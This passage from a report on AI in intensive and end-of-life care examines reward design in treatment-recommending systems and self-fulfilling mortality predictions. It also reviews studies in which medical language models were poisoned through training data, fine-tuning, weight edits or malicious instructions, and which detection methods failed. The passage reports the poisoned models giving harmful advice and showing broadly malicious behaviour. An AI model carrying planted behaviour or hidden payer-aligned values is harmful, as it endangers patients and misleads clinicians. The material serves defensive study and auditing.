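That is fairly encouraging, since many physicians improved on poor advice. But seeing the recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose exactly that plan (26.8%, up from 8.0%), and this effect did not clearly differ between good and bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that a system meant to improve on current practice will sometimes recommend things doctors would not have done, so they cannot treat every strange suggestion as a fault.

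### Reading the price of survival

A small example shows how a reward can determine whether treatment continues. Suppose a system scores survival at +100 and death at −100, and subtracts *c* points for each day in intensive care. Ten more days of intensive care would give a patient a 30% chance of survival. Comfort care would give no chance of survival and use no intensive-care days.

Continue: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−100) − 10c = −40 − 10c

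Stop: −100

The two are equal when c is 6. The system recommends continuing when c is lower and stopping when it is higher, although nothing about the patient has changed.

An auditor can work out from this what the system will pay for a life. Surviving instead of dying is worth 200 points. A treatment that lasts *d* days and adds a chance *p* of survival is therefore worth giving when 200p is more than c × d. Put another way, the system will spend at most 200/c days of intensive care for each life it expects to save:

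| Cost per day (c) | Most intensive-care days per life saved | Survival chance needed for a ten-day treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Anything above 0% |
| 1 | 200 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | 10% |
| 6 | 33 | 30% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |

If a day of intensive care costs, say, $5,000, then c = 2 implies that a life is worth $500,000, and c = 6 implies about $167,000. A hospital committee that would never endorse the second figure might readily approve "six points a day".

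The table also shows that if someone raised the cost c from 5 to 7, a patient would need a 35% chance of survival to receive a ten-day treatment, up from 25%. Patients with chances between 25% and 35%, who would probably die even with treatment, would no longer receive it. Patients with an 80% chance would be unaffected.

Auditors need to compare the reward values with each other, since doubling all of them changes no decision. They also need to look beyond any line labelled "cost", because the score for death also affects who is treated. If that score were −20 instead of −100, survival would be worth only 120 points more than death. At four points per day of treatment, the system would then continue for ten days only if the chance of survival were at least 33%, up from 20%.

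A vendor may refuse to disclose its reward function, much as the court in the Lokken case let UnitedHealth withhold nH Predict's source code. An auditor could still give the system invented patients who differ only in their chance of survival, and note where the advice changes. If it changes at 30% for a ten-day treatment, c is 6. This is harder with real systems because the software usually estimates the chance of survival itself, so the auditor can't set it directly. An approximate switching point is still useful because the hospital can compare it with last year's.

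Inverse reinforcement learning is a more formal way to infer a reward from decisions, and Yu and Huang (2023) applied it to sepsis in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. Its main weakness for auditing is that several different rewards can explain the same decisions. Some models learn their reward from human ratings, so there may be no readable formula for it. Abtahi and colleagues warn that an insider could corrupt those ratings.

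### When a cost term is legitimate

With c at zero, the system in the example would continue treatment for any chance of survival, no matter how small the chance or how long the treatment took. Few patients would want that, because intensive care can be painful and frightening. A patient who occupies a bed for a month also prevents others from using it.

Health services ration care, and some do it openly. NICE, which advises the NHS in England on what to fund, compares a treatment's cost with the quality-adjusted life years it provides, a measure that combines how long people live with how well. It publishes its methods, and patients' groups regularly dispute them. The AI Clinician's makers were also open about resources, listing reduced use of "precious intensive care resources" among the hoped-for benefits in their Health Research Authority summary.

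A hidden cost term is different because it misleads the doctor, who will normally read "comfort care recommended" as a judgement about the patient's chances. If the software weighed those chances against the price of a bed, the doctor may tell a family that treatment cannot help when it might help but costs too much.

Zhao wants developers to list every part of a reward, its scale and who chose it, and to show how the advice changes when the weights do. He also warns that rewarding short stays can encourage hospitals to discharge patients too early. A simple penalty for each day in hospital could have a worse effect, because it does not distinguish a patient who goes home from one who dies, any more than Medicare's hospice cap does. The reward needs a separate penalty for death, large enough to prevent this.

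In the example, enough days eventually outweigh even the −100 penalty for death, so Zhao argues that developers should not express absolute clinical limits only as large negative scores. A hospital could instead forbid the software to recommend stopping treatment unless staff have recorded the patient's wishes, a rule that no saving in bed-days would override.

### How the choice of outcome changes the advice

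A developer with no cost term and no bad intentions still has to decide what counts as success. Suppose a patient could have any of three treatments, with these invented results:

| | Leaves hospital alive | Alive at 90 days | Living independently at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Treatment B | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Treatment C | 45% | 35% | 25% |

A system that minimises deaths in hospital recommends A, one that maximises 90-day survival recommends B, and one that maximises independence recommends C. All three have legitimate objectives and correct data.

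Among the AI Clinician's Boston patients, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so about two in five of the deaths within 90 days came after discharge. A reward based on hospital deaths would have counted these patients as successes. The team trained the system on 90-day survival but tested it on hospital deaths, because the test hospitals had not recorded 90-day survival.

Developers could instead reward improvements in short-term signs such as blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues thought the AI Clinician's developers should have done so, because a system that ignores blood pressure might give vasopressors to people who do not need them. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve such signs have sometimes made long-term survival worse. Both dangers are real, and developers who combine the two kinds of reward must still decide how much weight to give each.

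A sensible-looking measure can also penalise treatment by accident. Many sepsis researchers use the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the heart and circulation part of SOFA depends on the dose of vasopressor. Raising the dose can therefore worsen the score immediately, before the drug has had time to help, so training a system to lower the score can reward it for withholding the drug.

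Quality of life may be closest to what many patients care about, but somebody has to decide how many points a life with severe disability is worth. If the number is low, the system will tend to recommend less treatment for people who were already disabled when they fell ill. Often, developers can't reward quality of life because their data don't record it. Kalimouttou and colleagues, for example, had no information on how well survivors could think or function afterwards.

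## Medical language models trained on corrupted data

The AI Clinician's developers could publish its reward as two numbers. A language model's objective is much harder to inspect, because the model learns how to respond to medical questions from its training text and from examples people give it later. An insider could change its advice by changing that material. Several teams have tested this by deliberately corrupting medical models. They changed the models' advice, often drastically, and the usual tests mostly failed to detect a problem.

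### False medical text in the original training data

A large language model starts by learning to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a large body of text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors.

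The team then tested the models on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers routinely use to evaluate medical AI. The corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones. A benchmark samples medical knowledge broadly, so a model can be badly wrong about a few subjects with little effect on its score.

A different check worked better. The researchers compared what the models wrote with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. They also reported an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines recall (the share of harmful passages caught) with precision (the share of alarms that were justified):

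F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With recall at 91.9%, precision works out to about 80%. For every 100 harmful passages, the check caught about 92 and raised about 23 false alarms. In a working hospital, almost every passage would be harmless, so false alarms would probably make up a much larger share of its alerts. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, says the check runs in near-real time on consumer hardware and does not depend on the model.

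A knowledge graph can only catch factual errors, such as the claim that aspirin is safe for a child recovering from flu. It is much less useful for checking a suggestion that comfort care might be kinder for a particular patient, which could be good or terrible advice depending on who the patient is.

Hospital staff would also have trouble carrying out this kind of attack because hospitals rarely train large models from scratch. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning* that 0.001% of The Pile is still a lot of text. Alber's experiment is better evidence that benchmarks are weak than of what a hospital insider could do.

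### Fine-tuning on harmful advice

Fine-tuning is more accessible to an insider, since vendors and some hospitals do it themselves. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used patient notes from the same Boston hospital database used to train the AI Clinician. Their corrupted examples covered prevention, diagnosis and treatment by discouraging vaccination, promoting unnecessary scans and recommending dangerous drug combinations. The team also fine-tuned each model on clean examples for comparison.

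These are the results for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3 70B:

| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3, clean | Llama-3.3, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| A CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| An MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

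Newer models were no harder to corrupt than older ones. The effect grew with the proportion of poisoned examples, and Yang and colleagues say a successful attack needed a substantial number of them. This suggests that someone who controls the fine-tuning data, such as a vendor's engineer, is more likely to carry out such an attack than a nurse whose notes make up a tiny part of the data.

Some models also gave strange advice before any fine-tuning. Llama-2 70B, an older model, recommended a vaccine for only 8% of patients, and fine-tuning on clean data raised this to 87%. A hospital that noticed a low vaccination rate could not conclude that somebody had tampered with its model unless it had a clean version for comparison.

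The team reported that poisoning had little or no effect on GPT-4o's scores on three medical benchmarks. This slightly understates the effect, because two of the nine comparisons between a clean and a poisoned model showed drops larger than sampling error would usually produce. The poisoned vaccine model scored 3.7 points lower on one benchmark, and the poisoned drug model scored 6.5 points lower on another. But the clean models also differed from one another. On that second benchmark, the poisoned drug model scored 61.2% and a clean model trained to recommend tests scored 61.6%, so the poisoned model's score would have looked ordinary without its clean counterpart for comparison.

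Goh and colleagues argue that exam questions are less likely to expose corrupted logic than harder tests, in which a model has to reason through a complicated case or write a management plan. This is plausible, but they present no measurements to support it.

Yang's team found one possible warning sign in the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. Fine-tuning changes these weights, and the largest changes were bigger when more of the training examples were poisoned. Shrinking the largest changes reduced the success rate of one attack, on X-ray recommendations, from 100% to 72%, but helped much less against others. A hospital could look for this sign only if the vendor let it inspect the weights, and it would need to know how much normal fine-tuning changes them.

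Xie and colleagues studied a narrower kind of damage. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on material that included faulty explanations about fever, then tested it on Chinese medical exam questions. Its accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on fever questions, from 79.8% to 71.6%, and by 3.2 points on the rest. The test had only 183 fever questions, so the larger drop amounts to about 15 more wrong answers. An even smaller model showed no clear effect, probably because it had too little medical knowledge to begin with.

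The study's most useful finding for defenders is that correct examples about fever offset part of the harm. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on plenty of well-checked material about a sensitive subject may therefore get some protection as well as better advice. A loss of accuracy alone is poor evidence of sabotage. Training the model only on correct material about other subjects lowered its overall accuracy by more than seven points, because small models tend to forget old knowledge as they learn new things.

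A person with access to a finished model may not need to touch its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes altering existing models directly and testing them on 1,025 false biomedical statements. The altered models tended to complete sentences with the false claim even when the researchers reworded the prompt, and a standard measure of their general language ability did not change. A hospital could download a model that someone outside had already altered in this way. Goh and colleagues cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which planted behaviour survived the main techniques for making models safe. A hospital therefore cannot count on its own fine-tuning to repair a corrupted model.

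### How many corrupted examples an insider would need

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 corrupted samples can be enough to compromise a model, however large the rest of the training data. This is much more alarming than Yang's results suggest. If they are right, an insider could compromise a model by adding 250 corrupted images to a collection of a million, about 0.025% of the total.

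The figure comes from experiments mostly on general image collections, standard language tasks and simulated environments, though some used medical images. None tested a system in use at a hospital. The language models had at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the largest models now used in health care.

The experiments also measured a particular kind of attack called a backdoor, in which a model is trained to behave harmfully only when the input contains a particular feature. The reported success rates, usually 60% or more, are the share of inputs with that feature that produced the harmful behaviour. Teaching a model an unusual response to an unusual feature is easier than changing its general medical advice, because nothing it has already learned conflicts with the new response.

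Xie and colleagues found this difference in their fever experiment, where the proportion of bad examples mattered as well as the number because correct medical knowledge competed with the false explanations. The two findings are compatible, since a few hundred samples may be enough to plant a hidden response for certain patients, while a general shift towards stopping treatment would probably require control over a larger part of the training data.

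Abtahi and colleagues then applied the laboratory results to eight invented scenarios. In one, an insider with access to a hospital's feedback system corrupts the ratings that train a clinical language model, and the model learns to favour certain drugs. In another, someone corrupts a vendor's model before 50 to 200 institutions buy it. The researchers rated their confidence as medium in five scenarios and low in the other three, including the two about scarce life-saving treatment (organ transplants and crisis triage).

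Their widely repeated conclusions rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| A few hundred samples can plant a backdoor | Laboratory experiments, mostly outside medicine |
| Hospital staff could add such samples in their ordinary work | Reasoning about jobs and the flow of data |
| Detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months | Expert judgement |
| Comparing several models could reveal the attack | A proposal that nobody has validated in hospitals |

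The delay is the least reliable of these. Elsewhere, the same article gives it as 6 to 24 months, as 12 to 24 months or more, and as three to five years for organ allocation. A delay this long is plausible, given how long Practice Fusion's alert ran, but nobody has measured one.

The article rightly points out that staff can still corrupt the training data when a hospital builds its own model to avoid depending on a vendor. The hospital probably has fewer security specialists than a large company, and it may have started from a downloaded model that someone else had already altered.

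### Disagreement between models as a warning

Abtahi and colleagues propose a defence called MEDLEY. A hospital would run several models on the same patients, record where they disagree, and ask staff to investigate unusual patterns. The models could come from different vendors, or the hospital could compare a model's current version with older ones. A corrupted model should then start to disagree with the others.

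Detecting corruption by comparing two models is difficult because some disagreement is normal. Even expert radiologists disagree on roughly 3% to 5% of cases, according to the article. Suppose two models disagree about 4% of the 10,000 patients a hospital sees each year, or 400 people. If someone corrupts one model so that it gives wrong advice about 50 more patients, the total rises to about 450. Staff might notice the increase but could easily attribute it to an update or a change in the mix of patients.

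If those 50 patients all belonged to a group of 500, such as people with advanced dementia, disagreements in that group would rise from about 20 to nearly 70, which would be hard to miss. MEDLEY is meant to look for concentrations like this instead of treating every disagreement as a possible attack, but it can find one only if the hospital examines the right group.

The method also depends on the models being truly different. If a hospital trains two of them on its own corrupt records, both may give the same bad advice without triggering an alarm. Privacy rules can also complicate the search, because it involves comparing many patients' records, although Abtahi and colleagues describe this as an operational hurdle and not an outright legal bar. They accept that MEDLEY needs testing before any hospital relies on it. Its running costs, false-alarm rate and burden on clinicians are unknown.

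### Broad misbehaviour after bad medical advice

Conversations unrelated to medicine might reveal that a model has been corrupted. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several subjects, including health. They then asked it 44 unrelated or loosely related questions and counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on incorrect advice gave such answers, while those trained on correct advice behaved normally. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of this behaviour than absurdly wrong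 advice.

According to the researchers, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including some nasty ones. Training it on harmful advice strengthens the nasty characters, because they would give such advice, and the model also picks up their other habits.

If training on corrupted medical data always caused bad behaviour on other subjects too, a hospital could expect to detect a manipulated medical assistant by asking it a few dozen general questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) offers some support for this idea, citing research in which no method could fully confine the bad behaviour to the subject of the corrupted data.

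The test would still miss many corrupted models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with health advice, broad misbehaviour appeared when about 25% of the training examples were wrong. At 5%, the model gave no misaligned answers in the behaviour tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models partly on bad medical advice and partly on ordinary conversations, and neither showed more than negligible broad misbehaviour. Broad misbehaviour, such as suggesting bank robbery, is clearly a reason to investigate a model, but a model that doesn't show it could still be giving dangerous medical advice.

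Measurements of the effect are unreliable too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) explain that the reported rate depends on which questions researchers ask, which model grades the answers and where they set the pass mark. They tested eight open models after training on 13 datasets, using 3,202 items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall rate could behave very differently. A hospital that checked only for abusive language, for instance, might miss a model that had become deceptive.

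Looking inside the model may be more promising. Wang and colleagues tracked a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". This activity rose substantially when only 5% of the health advice was wrong, before the behaviour tests detected a problem. But they knew what they were looking for and could compare the model before and after a short round of fine-tuning. A hospital usually has neither advantage, so the vendor would probably have to run this check. The check is therefore of little use if the vendor is the suspect.

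None of these experiments included advice to stop treatment, so it is also unclear whether such advice would have the same side effect as advice that is simply wrong. The effect may differ because stopping treatment is right for many patients, whereas never seeing a doctor is bad advice for nearly everyone.

### GPT-4 as doctor and as insurer

An insider can also change a model's written instructions without altering its training. Yang and colleagues found that this worked about as well as fine-tuning. Malicious instructions cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88% of patients to 6% and raised its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations from 1% to 61%. PMC-Llama 13B, a model specialised in medicine, was the least affected, apparently because it was bad at following instructions in general.

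Those instructions called for harmful advice. An older demonstration with GPT-4 is more unsettling because nothing in it was plainly harmful. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) described a 14-year-old boy who was short but had no known disease. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a standard test. The usual American cut-off for normal is 10, but many other countries use 7, so whether he counted as deficient depended on the country. The team gave GPT-4 the same case three times and told it to take the view of his doctor, an insurance company or his parents.

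Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a borderline case in which GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when acting as the doctor, but gave a scientifically grounded reason to refuse it when acting as the insurer. Both answers were defensible. The demonstration covered only one case and a model that is now old, so it doesn't show how often or how much a role changes the advice.

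Yu and colleagues separate the probability of an outcome from its utility, or how much somebody values it. The doctor and the insurer could agree on the chance that the boy would grow another two centimetres and still disagree about whether that was worth two years of daily injections. A role instruction can change how a model values an outcome without changing its estimate of the probability. An assistant told to represent the payer might report the chances of a patient near the end of life accurately but describe them as too small to justify another week of intensive care, and a fact-checker would find no error.

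Anyone allowed to read the assistant's role instructions could at least spot a line about protecting the insurer's interests, but the doctor using the assistant normally sees only the answer.

### From vaccine advice to end-of-life advice

None of these experiments measured advice about withdrawing care, resuscitation or hospice. The closest work planted backdoors in software that predicts death in hospital, which is a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues made their models recommend more scans, a form of overtreatment. A method that can make a model advise against vaccines would probably also affect its advice about ventilators, but the size of that effect is unknown.

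End-of-life advice could be easier to corrupt without anyone noticing. Nearly every model trained on clean data recommended vaccines for nearly every patient, so a drop to 20% is obvious. Comfort care has no comparable normal rate, so a rise from 14% of very sick patients one year to 17% the next would not stand out.

Corrupting a model's advice on stopping treatment could also be harder than corrupting its advice on vaccines. Many models are trained to be cautious about death and self-harm, and this training might weaken the effect of corrupted data or make a corrupted answer sound odd. Hospitals also tend to hold meetings, talk with the family and get second opinions before stopping treatment, which they seldom do for a vaccine recommendation.

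The laboratory models were much simpler than a hospital product. A commercial assistant may look up guidelines, pass its answer through filters and draw on the patient's full record. Each of these steps could block bad advice or give an insider another place to interfere. The experiments also measured only the model's output, so they could not show whether anyone would have acted on it.

### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

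Goh and colleagues call human review the most critical layer of defence for high-impact actions. Research on ordinary AI errors gives a rough idea of how well such review works.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A reasonably good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia too often in people over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. These should have made the bias visible, but they did not clearly help.

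Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group classified 19.8% of scans correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. All the groups got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct. The radiologists did not read the same scans without suggestions, so some of the errors may have come from difficult images.

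The intensive-care physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment coped better with poor advice, but seeing a recommendation still led about 19 more in every 100 to choose exactly that plan. If a corrupted assistant wrongly recommended stopping treatment for 1,000 patients and had the same effect, physicians would choose to stop treatment for about 190 of them because of the recommendation. This estimate is crude because the physicians in the experiment were choosing between treatments on paper, with no family present.

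Working conditions could raise the number. Han and colleagues suggest that clinicians short of time may not check an answer against the guidelines, particularly when the difference is subtle. They offer no data on this, but unlike a doctor at the end of a night shift, the people in these experiments had only one case to consider and knew that researchers were studying their decisions.

All three experiments measured individual decisions. A physician who overrules a bad recommendation protects that patient, but the next patient gets advice from the same software unless the physician reports the problem and somebody looks for its cause.

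## Predictions of death that make themselves true

A wrong prediction of death can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a doctor accepts the prediction and stops treatment, the patient usually dies, and anyone who checks the records later will count the prediction as correct. The patient may survive and show that the model was mistaken if the doctor overrules it.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* illustrates the problem with an imagined patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after his heart stopped. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctor and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever find out.

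### How withdrawal hides a wrong prediction

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as hopeless, although 30 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors ignore the model and treat everyone fully, 70 patients die and the hospital can see that the model was wrong about the other 30. If doctors stop treatment for everyone, all 100 die and all 100 predictions appear correct.

In practice doctors will follow the model for some patients and not for others. Let *s* be the share of flagged patients who would survive with treatment, and *w* the share whose treatment doctors stop. If doctors pick those patients without regard to their real chances, then:

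share of flagged patients who die = 1 − s × (1 − w)

When s is 30% and w is 50%, 85% of the flagged patients die. With a better model, for which s is 15%, 85% would also die if doctors ignored it completely. The death rate therefore doesn't show whether withdrawal caused 15 deaths per 100 flagged patients, as in the first case, or none, as in the second.

A hospital that records every withdrawal knows w but still has to guess s, because doctors tend to keep treating the patients who look strongest, and their survival is weak evidence of how the others would have done. These problems would help an insider who secretly raised patients' predicted risk, since each wrongful withdrawal would remove the evidence that the score was wrong.

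### A proof that accurate models can do harm

Researchers usually judge a prediction model by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, which the AUC measures. Calibration is how closely its predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of death will die.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well. They consider a hospital that treats everyone until it adopts a model that predicts each patient's chance of a good outcome, and then treats only patients above some threshold. The model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse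 than before. If the treatment helps every group, the model is always self-fulfilling, regardless of how good its predictions were at first. It is also harmful, because some patients no longer get an effective treatment.

Their example is a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, because of its side effects. The centre reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, which means people with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre ends up treating the wrong people. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result could look like this:

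| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (everyone treated) | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After (only slow-growing treated) | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUC improves because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Calibration is a better check here, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has not changed patients' outcomes, because either doctors treated patients as they had before or the treatment made no difference to those whose care changed.

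That result might help to clear a model of suspicion, but only if somebody checks the model's calibration before deployment as well as after. Suppose an insider alters the cancer centre's model so that it predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. Doctors stop treating those patients, 20% survive, and the altered model looks well calibrated. To catch this, the hospital would have to test the version in use on patients from before it influenced anyone's care.

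A model's accuracy can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors treat patients more aggressively when the model predicts a high risk of death, and more of those patients survive, its predictions will look less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC alone might then scrap a tool that was saving lives.

The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had treated every patient alike. Real wards are more complicated, but the team's simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models with ordinary treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance.

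Developers still test new models mostly against recorded deaths. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) introduces a model that predicts death within 7, 14 or 30 days of a hospital admission, and within as few as three days of entering a hospice. Its makers compared the predictions with the deaths that followed. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses the records available eight hours after a patient arrives in the emergency department to estimate the patient's risk of dying. It scored 0.90 at ranking 652 patients with brain haemorrhage by that risk. As with the AI Clinician, such tests show only what happened under the care patients received, including early withdrawal of treatment.

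Models that predict death sometimes use decisions to limit care as inputs. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* presents one model that includes do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care, and another that leaves them out. The researchers suggest using the model without them early in a hospital stay and the model with them later, when it could support discussions about the goals of care. A patient who has declined only resuscitation might then get a higher risk score because of that choice, and the score could prompt a discussion about giving up other treatment too.

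### Evidence from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest

Intensive-care doctors have worried about this problem for years, particularly with patients who remain unconscious after their hearts restart. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* describes a recent hospital series in which doctors withdrew treatment from 69 patients because of a poor neurological prognosis. Of these patients, 68 died in hospital, but their deaths are not evidence that the prognoses were right.

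In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to review cases from a Pittsburgh hospital registry to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients, 1,431 had died without it being clear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of expected brain damage. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, and decisions to withhold treatment may also have contributed to those deaths. Three or four experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

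In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert put the patient's chance of survival at 1% or more. The typical estimate was below 1%, however, so this figure does not mean that most of these patients could have lived. All the experts agreed on a chance of at least 1% in only 15.9% of cases, and at least one expert saw a chance of 10% or more in 14.2%. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

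A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate.

These deaths then become training data. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar group of 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them, it was impossible to know whether they could have recovered. Developers have often labelled all such patients as unable to recover. Here that would mean guessing the outcome for 57% of the patients, and the resulting model would largely learn to predict when doctors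 stop treatment.

Shen and colleagues instead tested models separately on patients with known outcomes and on those with unknown outcomes, using the experts' estimates as a rough guide for the second group. Models with similar AUCs on the first group gave substantially different probabilities for the second. Making their own model agree better with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. A vendor could therefore choose the most pessimistic of several models that look equally good on the usual test, and the hospital's evaluation would not reveal the choice.

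Other evidence suggests that the bias is smaller than critics fear. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. Of the 29 recovering patients whose eye reflexes were tested in the first week, 5 had an unfavourable result. But no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

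The team also examined 39 patients whom it had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, so most of the withdrawals were probably based on a correct prognosis. But the study had only 33 good outcomes, so a true error rate of several per cent could easily have produced no errors by luck. The finding also applies to careful doctors who combine several tests, and can't be extended to a score that somebody has altered.

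### Trials of mortality predictions as prompts

Predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. These predictions are usually meant to start a conversation, as with Epic's index.

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial in nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, and a risk of 10% or more counted as high. Clinicians got a weekly list of their high-risk patients, a text message on the morning of the appointment, and an email comparing them with their colleagues. The clinics started at different times, in random order.

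The share of high-risk patients' visits with a documented conversation about the patient's illness and priorities rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Chemotherapy that late seldom helps and can make someone's last days worse, so the drop is a benefit. Deaths in hospital, intensive care near the end of life and hospice enrolment did not clearly change.

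About 35% of the patients the model flagged as high-risk died during the study, and the rest were still alive at the end. The model's cut-off is acceptable for prompting a conversation, but it would be disastrous as a rule for stopping treatment. The published results don't compare survival with and without the prompts, so they can't show whether the prompts shortened or lengthened patients' lives.

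Penn's cancer centre made the text reminders routine. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial there with 4,450 high-risk patients. Reminders alone led to documented conversations with 11.2% of patients, and adding a short patient questionnaire and comparing clinicians with their colleagues raised this to 14.1%. Of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire, 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. The model had rated all of them high-risk, so clinicians cannot infer from a high score whether a patient wants less treatment. An insurer such as UnitedHealth, which uses its own mortality score to inform these conversations, saves money when patients choose less treatment.

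Seeing a prediction changes what doctors expect. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 cancer doctors estimated how long three fictional lung-cancer patients would live, before and after seeing an imaginary algorithm's estimate. The share of accurate answers rose from 54.9% to about 76%. But the researchers took both the algorithm's estimate and the "correct" answer from the same prognostic index, so the improvement mostly shows that doctors moved toward the algorithm's estimate. They might also have moved toward a false estimate, but the study did not test this. The doctors' recommendations about palliative care and planning hardly changed, perhaps because both are standard advice for such patients.

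Some clinicians want to use predictions closer to the moment of decision. *Integrating rapid response systems and patient centered goals of care discussions* proposes combining them with the work of the emergency teams called when a hospital patient suddenly gets worse. The aims include more informed discussions with patients and less spending on futile treatment. No automated tool has yet been validated for this purpose. Such a tool would be riskier than an outpatient prompt, because a frightened family might have only minutes to weigh the score.

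### How a preselected answer changes patients' choices

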